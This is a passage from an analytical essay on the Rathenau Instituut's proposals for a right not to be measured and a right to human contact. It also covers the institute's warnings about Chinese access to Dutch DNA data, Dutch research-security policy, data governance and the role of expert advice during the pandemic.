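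The first right is harder to apply to automated benefits decisions. Suppose a computer stops a man's allowance because records suggest that he lives with a partner. The agency needs to know his income and household to decide whether he is entitled to the allowance, so he cannot refuse all measurement and still expect to be paid. He could have a right to refuse something narrower, such as being profiled as a likely fraudster because of where he lives.

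The right to human contact is more useful to him. The Council of Europe's *In the era of artificial intelligence* describes software that wrongly excluded people from healthcare and disability benefits, with dire consequences. Peters told Computable that citizens want to know who will explain a refusal and whom they can turn to, and that being heard is often more important than being proved right. That may be true for a parking permit, but a man who cannot pay his rent also needs the decision corrected, so contact is meaningful to him only if the official can overrule the computer.

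### Does existing law already cover them?

Ollongren's main objection was that the first right already existed. She described it as a right not to be structurally and secretly watched or influenced. Article 10 of the Dutch constitution allows the government to intrude on private life only under an act of parliament. Article 8 of the European Convention requires any intrusion to be foreseeable to citizens and necessary in a democratic society. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against companies through rules on consent, duties for whoever processes the data, and a right to information.

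The two sides were closer than this suggests. Van Est and Gerritsen had asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far the right to privacy already implies a right not to be measured, analysed or coached. If it implies all of that, they lose only the separate name. But Ollongren's wording was narrower than theirs. A ban on secret surveillance would not help the woman, because her care robot watches her openly.

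Le Déaut's report contains a better reply. Politicians discuss surveillance one application at a time, and each debate ends in a compromise that mostly favours security or the economy. Each compromise may be lawful and even sensible, but together they gradually eliminate anonymity. When Dutch consumers worried that shops were following them through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, two members of the government advised them to turn their phones off. Consent is similarly weak when a website admits only visitors who agree to tracking. A general right to refuse would oblige governments to preserve some way of living without being tracked, which reviewing each application separately does not guarantee.

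The right's main drawback is its generality, because a court would need to know which measurements a person may refuse. Peters gave the example of Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven that she had visited, where the authorities combine video, sound and social media to anticipate trouble. She thought it a successful use of technology for safety, because faces were unrecognisable in the images. But the system still measures and analyses the people in the street. Either the right allows this when nobody can identify them, which makes it close to existing privacy law, or it forbids a system that Peters praised.

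The cabinet was more sympathetic to the right to human contact. Ollongren called human contact a public value with features of a human right, connected it to human dignity, and promised to include it in a request for advice from the Scientific Council for Government Policy. She also pointed to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. That article gives less protection than she implied in her letter. It allows national law to authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards, and benefits decisions usually rest on national law. It also does not cover whether a person or a robot helps someone out of bed. The objection that existing law is enough is therefore fairly strong for the first right but weak for the right to human contact.

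### What the Council of Europe adopted

Peters said in 2021 that the Council of Europe had "ultimately" adopted the institute's advice. *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, a recommendation of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly dated 28 April 2017, supports a weaker version of this claim. The Assembly proposed drawing up guidelines on recognising new rights. The rights included the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking and influence by a "coach", and the right of elderly and disabled people to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot. That passage does not mention automated government decisions, which Peters included in the right to human contact.

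The recommendation is not binding. The Assembly addresses recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments and may decline to follow them. The Assembly therefore endorsed the idea of both rights but had no power to create them.

Later legislation addressed some of the same concerns but did not adopt either right as the institute had formulated it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on artificial intelligence obliges the states that ratify it to protect dignity, individual autonomy and privacy. They must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine, but this does not entitle anyone to deal with a human instead. The EU's 2024 AI Act bans certain harmful forms of manipulation. It also provides for human oversight of systems that authorities use to decide on benefits, and for an explanation to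 the people affected. These provisions offer some help to the man who lost his allowance, but neither text gives the woman with the care robot a general right to insist on a nurse.

### Technological citizenship and the coronavirus pass

Peters connected the two rights to what the institute calls technological citizenship, meaning that citizens have a real say in which technology is needed and how it is developed and used. She described it to the Holst Centre as the emancipation of ordinary citizens in relation to experts. A person must be able to decide that they do not need a technology, and must equally have the right to use it. The right to refuse is of little use to someone who then loses access to a doctor or a government office.

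The coronavirus pass of 2021 raised this problem for the whole population. The government wanted to reopen society by having people show a code, first called a COVID-19 passport. In a Message to Parliament, the Rathenau Instituut pointed out that the plan affected fundamental and human rights, and stressed that the government should periodically assess whether the pass was still necessary.

The advice follows the same reasoning as the human rights report. People could refuse the pass only by staying away from places that required it, so their choice was less free than it looked. A serious epidemic can justify that pressure for a time. As infections fall, the justification weakens, but the equipment and the habit of checking people remain. Periodic review requires the government to show that it still needs the pass.

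## Control over knowledge: DNA data, China and expert advice

In the summer of 2020 the Rathenau Instituut and Clingendael, an institute for international relations, concluded that China influenced Dutch research. That November several researchers at Wageningen University & Research, the main Dutch centre for agricultural science, told the university magazine Resource that China did not influence their work. Peters called the researchers' attitude naive. She was less concerned about China changing what they wrote than about who controlled the knowledge afterwards.

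### The dispute with Wageningen

The researchers relied on long experience and on the openness of their field. The economist Nico Heerink sent Resource (2020) six recent publications on sensitive subjects such as pesticide use and the confiscation of farmland, often with a Chinese lead author. Silke Hemming organised a greenhouse competition with money from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and said Tencent had the same access to the university's data as anyone else. But Heerink advised letting the Chinese partner deliver any criticism, and colleagues agreed that open discussion of Taiwan or Hong Kong was impossible. The rector, Arthur Mol, was more careful, saying the university must not be naive and should think about ownership and partners before starting a project, for example on genome editing.

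Two weeks later Resource (2020) published readers' reactions. The plant pathologist Francie Govers had been reviewing a Chinese paper on a potato disease when its authors replaced the standard map of China with one that showed disputed islands in the South China Sea as Chinese. Peters's criticism appeared on the same page, and she explained it in December in Resource's *Science and technology have become political*.

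Peters began with BGI, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute. Wageningen regularly sent it plant DNA for sequencing, which means reading the order of its chemical letters and storing it as a file. BGI is fast and cheap. According to Peters, it also keeps a copy of the file. She said China was building a digital gene bank of all animal and plant species, "a sort of Google for DNA information", and that Dutch hospitals sent human DNA to China for sequencing too.

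Peters did not object to collecting DNA data as long as everyone shared it. She doubted that Europeans had access to the Chinese data, and noted that China did not send blood samples to Europe or the United States. In her view, companies were monopolising knowledge of genes and artificial intelligence, and intelligence services were stealing it. She thought such knowledge had therefore become a means of political power, and that a country without it would have to accept the terms of those who had it.

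Her example of such terms was the American patenting of CRISPR-Cas. In her "rough summary", Dutch researchers had helped to discover it, the French had made it into a tool and the Americans had patented it, so Americans now decided what it cost and who could use it. She concluded that a university should choose its partners and set its conditions before a project starts, whichever country the partner comes from.

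She advised universities to look for long-term partners known to be willing to make technology widely available. She also advised them to find out where their sensitive data were and keep the data in a kind of biosafety laboratory that nothing may leave. Researchers who use police or supermarket data already work in those organisations' buildings, so the data stay there.

Deciding which data to share and which to withhold is difficult when the same data have good and bad uses. Peters pointed out that information about animal diseases can protect the food supply or help someone prepare biological warfare.

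### What the university's reply answers

Wageningen replied that it had commercial contracts with the listed company BGI Genomics, which destroys all samples and sequence data when a contract ends. The university's own gene bank worked with the China National GeneBank, a non-profit organisation that also falls under BGI. Internal guidelines covered integrity, intellectual property, ethics and corruption.

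For the commercial contracts, this contradicts Peters's claim that BGI keeps a copy, if BGI does as it promised. A customer cannot easily verify whether BGI has deleted a file from every server, and the university did not mention any check.

The promise does not apply to Wageningen's lettuce collection. Under the agreement described in Resource's *All lettuce in Wageningen gene bank to be sequenced in China*, BGI sequences about 2,500 samples for free and keeps access to the results. The Dutch gene bank waits 18 months after the project ends before giving the data to its other clients, which gives Wageningen and BGI a head start in finding useful genes. The Dutch gene bank's head, Theo van Hintum, said in Resource's *China retains access to Dutch lettuce DNA* (2020) that the data would first appear in the Chinese gene bank's public database, and perhaps later in a European one.

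Van Hintum had good reasons for the agreement. Anyone can request the seeds, so BGI could have sequenced them without sharing anything. An earlier Dutch project had managed only 100 samples. He had also tested BGI's first dataset and found it good and complete. A later notice, Wageningen University & Research's *DNA sequence data of 445 SSD lines of lettuce available*, confirms that these sequences are freely accessible in the Chinese archive. Peters's complaint about one-sided access is therefore weak for lettuce, except that BGI had a head start. Breeders do depend on a database in China, but the university could solve that by keeping a public copy in Europe.

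Her argument is stronger for human DNA, which the university's reply did not cover. The Strategist's *China’s extensive use of genetic information sounds a warning* cites a Reuters finding that the China National GeneBank held genetic data from at least 500 women who had taken BGI's prenatal tests, including women outside China. This shows that data from a medical test can end up in the gene bank, though it does not prove misuse.

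Some evidence also suggests that access is not mutual. In *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for a US commission on relations with China, the Belgian bioinformatician Yves Moreau reported that Chinese rules made it increasingly difficult for Western scientists to work with Chinese participants' biological data. From a limited number of conversations, he had the impression that these scientists were giving up such research. The rules also bind Chinese organisations, and the authorities penalised BGI itself in 2018.

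The university did not dispute Peters's broader point that knowledge had become political. It said it already chose its partners carefully, but an outsider could not judge this from an internal memo. This does not contradict Heerink, who may well have been free to write what he liked even though BGI kept data from a different project.

### Dutch policy on research security

The Dutch government (2020) set out its plans for research security that same November. It defined research security mainly as preventing the unwanted transfer of sensitive knowledge and technology that would harm national security or Dutch innovation. The definition also covers covert influence on universities by foreign states.

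In January 2021 the institute responded with a Message to Parliament, *Kennisveiligheid in hoger onderwijs en wetenschap*. The share of Dutch publications with a Chinese co-author had risen from 2.4% in 2010 to 6.8% in 2019. Nobody knew how much research money came from "unfree" countries, and there was no central register of cooperation with partners outside the EU. The institute suggested that universities set up committees to review security risks, as they already do for ethics, and use standard contracts that let them end a partnership if the partner breaks agreements on open data or intellectual property. These measures would have given universities a procedure for setting conditions beforehand, as Peters wanted.

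As of late 2026, universities and other research institutions are primarily responsible for their own security. EU sanctions prohibit them from transferring certain knowledge to North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia. A national guideline helps them assess other risks. They can also ask a government contact point for advice, which is not binding, according to an evaluation by the consultancy Dialogic. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Aanpak Kennisveiligheid* (2026), the contact point has advised more than 640 times in four years, and institutions will receive €80 million up to 2031 for digital and physical protection. The minister can use existing powers to intervene if a partnership endangers national security.

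No law yet requires the government to screen researchers. In the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), the minister, Rianne Letschert, concluded that broad screening was not feasible. According to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), she is studying a narrower version, which may exempt students and cover fewer fields. Bergshoeff reports in *Kennisveiligheid* (2026) that the research organisation RAND Europe has warned that the government cannot leave screening entirely to the institutions.

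Experience since 2020 shows that both of Peters's proposals have serious drawbacks. Institutions told the ministry that separating sensitive knowledge from the rest would be a major practical and financial challenge. Hundreds of partnerships and job applications have also failed because security teams advised against them. Some of those decisions were surely right, but the drawbacks are a good reason to limit secure rooms and strict conditions to the small part of research that needs them.

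### Data as the new plastic

Peters returned to the control of data in *Data zijn het nieuwe plastic*, which the institute published in 2021. She argued that data, like plastic, is useful and easy to produce but piles up because too few people plan for the waste. Storage was already expensive and used a lot of energy, and data centres were taking up public space. She warned that the government would have an enormous management problem if it did not handle data "hygienically".

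Peters's remedy, which came from the inspectorate for government information and heritage, was for agencies to decide in advance what information to keep and for how long, so that they could still account for their actions. She thought companies were ahead of the government here, because Apple and Google kept much of their users' data on the phone and deleted it after turning it into profiles. This saves storage, but she acknowledged that it does not solve the privacy problem, because the profiles remain.

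Besides arguing for deleting data, Peters also thought the country needed certain data and was losing control of them. Solar and wind power depend on the weather, so households that generate their own electricity need a smart meter to help match supply with demand. By her account, Google's meter measured every second, while the energy company's measured every quarter of an hour. Google could also combine the readings with other information, such as whether anyone was at home, so the large platforms could match supply and demand better than the government could. The Netherlands had forbidden the companies that run the public energy network to make a profit, which left them less money to invest in innovation.

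She therefore called for a national data strategy. She did not set out its contents, but her example suggests that it would at least have to determine who may collect energy data, in how much detail, and who may use them to run the system. Readings taken every second show demand precisely, but they also reveal much more about daily life, and the proposed right not to be measured was meant to limit such exposure. Quarter-hourly readings may be enough for many purposes, in which case the government could regulate the platforms' access instead of trying to collect as much data as they do.

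Peters thought big data posed a greater danger than the loss of privacy. At an earlier debate about technology on farms, she warned that farmers and society might not get the technology they really needed, the Dutch consultancy CLM reported. Whoever holds the data can decide what to develop, and a platform has little reason to develop something farmers need if it earns nothing from it.

### Tentative governance

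Since nobody can predict which solutions will work, Peters recommended what the institute calls tentative governance. A government tries something out, expands it if it works, and stops if the effects are undesirable. Local experiments also give residents a say, for instance on whether they would rather live under a wind turbine or use another source of energy.

Peters admitted that this was a "very messy" way to innovate. Results are hard to predict, and the government has to add up the local initiatives to check whether the country is meeting its national and international obligations. A hundred towns may each have a popular energy plan and together still produce too little clean power. The government would then have to ask some towns to do more than they chose, which would give them less say.

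Peters did not discuss how hard it can be to stop an experiment. In the same interview she said that poor farmers on the sandy soils had once needed fertiliser to produce enough food, and that policies that grew out of that poverty still keep Dutch agriculture working as it does. She also said that investors in green technology want certainty and that the government needs a multi-year strategy. A government that may stop an experiment at any time gives investors less certainty, but it could reduce this conflict by fixing its goals for years ahead and announcing in advance which results would end an experiment.

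Some technologies are unsuitable for trial and error. Peters thought that even geo-engineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, would lead to tentative governance, though with international agreements and legal rules. But a large intervention can affect other countries before anyone understands its effects, and stopping it suddenly could also cause harm. Changing embryo DNA raises a similar problem.

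### Experts and political choices

Peters also criticized the idea of evidence-based policy, in which research is supposed to show what the government should do. She thought that in practice evidence only informs policy, because every policy also involves a choice between values. During the coronavirus pandemic the cabinet relied on the Outbreak Management Team (OMT), its group of medical experts. In her view politicians felt safe letting doctors decide, since that gave them an answer. But the cabinet was still making choices, and if it did not explain them, the House had to guess its reasons.

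Epidemiologists can estimate, for example, how many infections closing schools will prevent, but they cannot calculate how many lost lessons that is worth. If a minister says only that the OMT recommended the closure, a member of parliament who would choose differently can do little except argue with the epidemiologists. Peters thought members needed to ask what the cabinet had weighed, who would benefit and who would be worse off, and that they did not have to be experts to do so.

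She also believed that hiding these choices would eventually reduce public support for the government. Citing the institute's 2018 survey, she said the Dutch trust science more than people like to claim, but trust it less when government or business applies it. The Rathenau Instituut based its 2021 warning about losing that trust partly on focus groups, which can show why people might lose trust but not how many would.

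The surveys support only part of her argument. The record score of 7.4 in 2021 came more than a year into the pandemic, so the cabinet's reliance on the OMT had not yet visibly damaged trust in science as a whole. People may also trust applied science less simply because they trust ministers and companies less than researchers. In that case, explaining the values behind a decision might help only a little.

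There is a strong case for deferring to experts in an emergency. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold during a week of debate. Ministers who overrule their medical advisers may be guided by wishful thinking or the next election, and people may follow a rule more readily if they believe it is medically necessary. The OMT also had only an advisory role, and the cabinet remained answerable to parliament.

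These reasons are most convincing in the first weeks of an outbreak. Months later, parliament has time to debate a curfew or a school closure properly. Even at the start, ministers can briefly explain why they are deferring to the OMT. They could announce, for example, that for the next month their top priority is keeping hospitals open and that they will follow the OMT on how to do it. This would satisfy most of Peters's demand without delaying the response.
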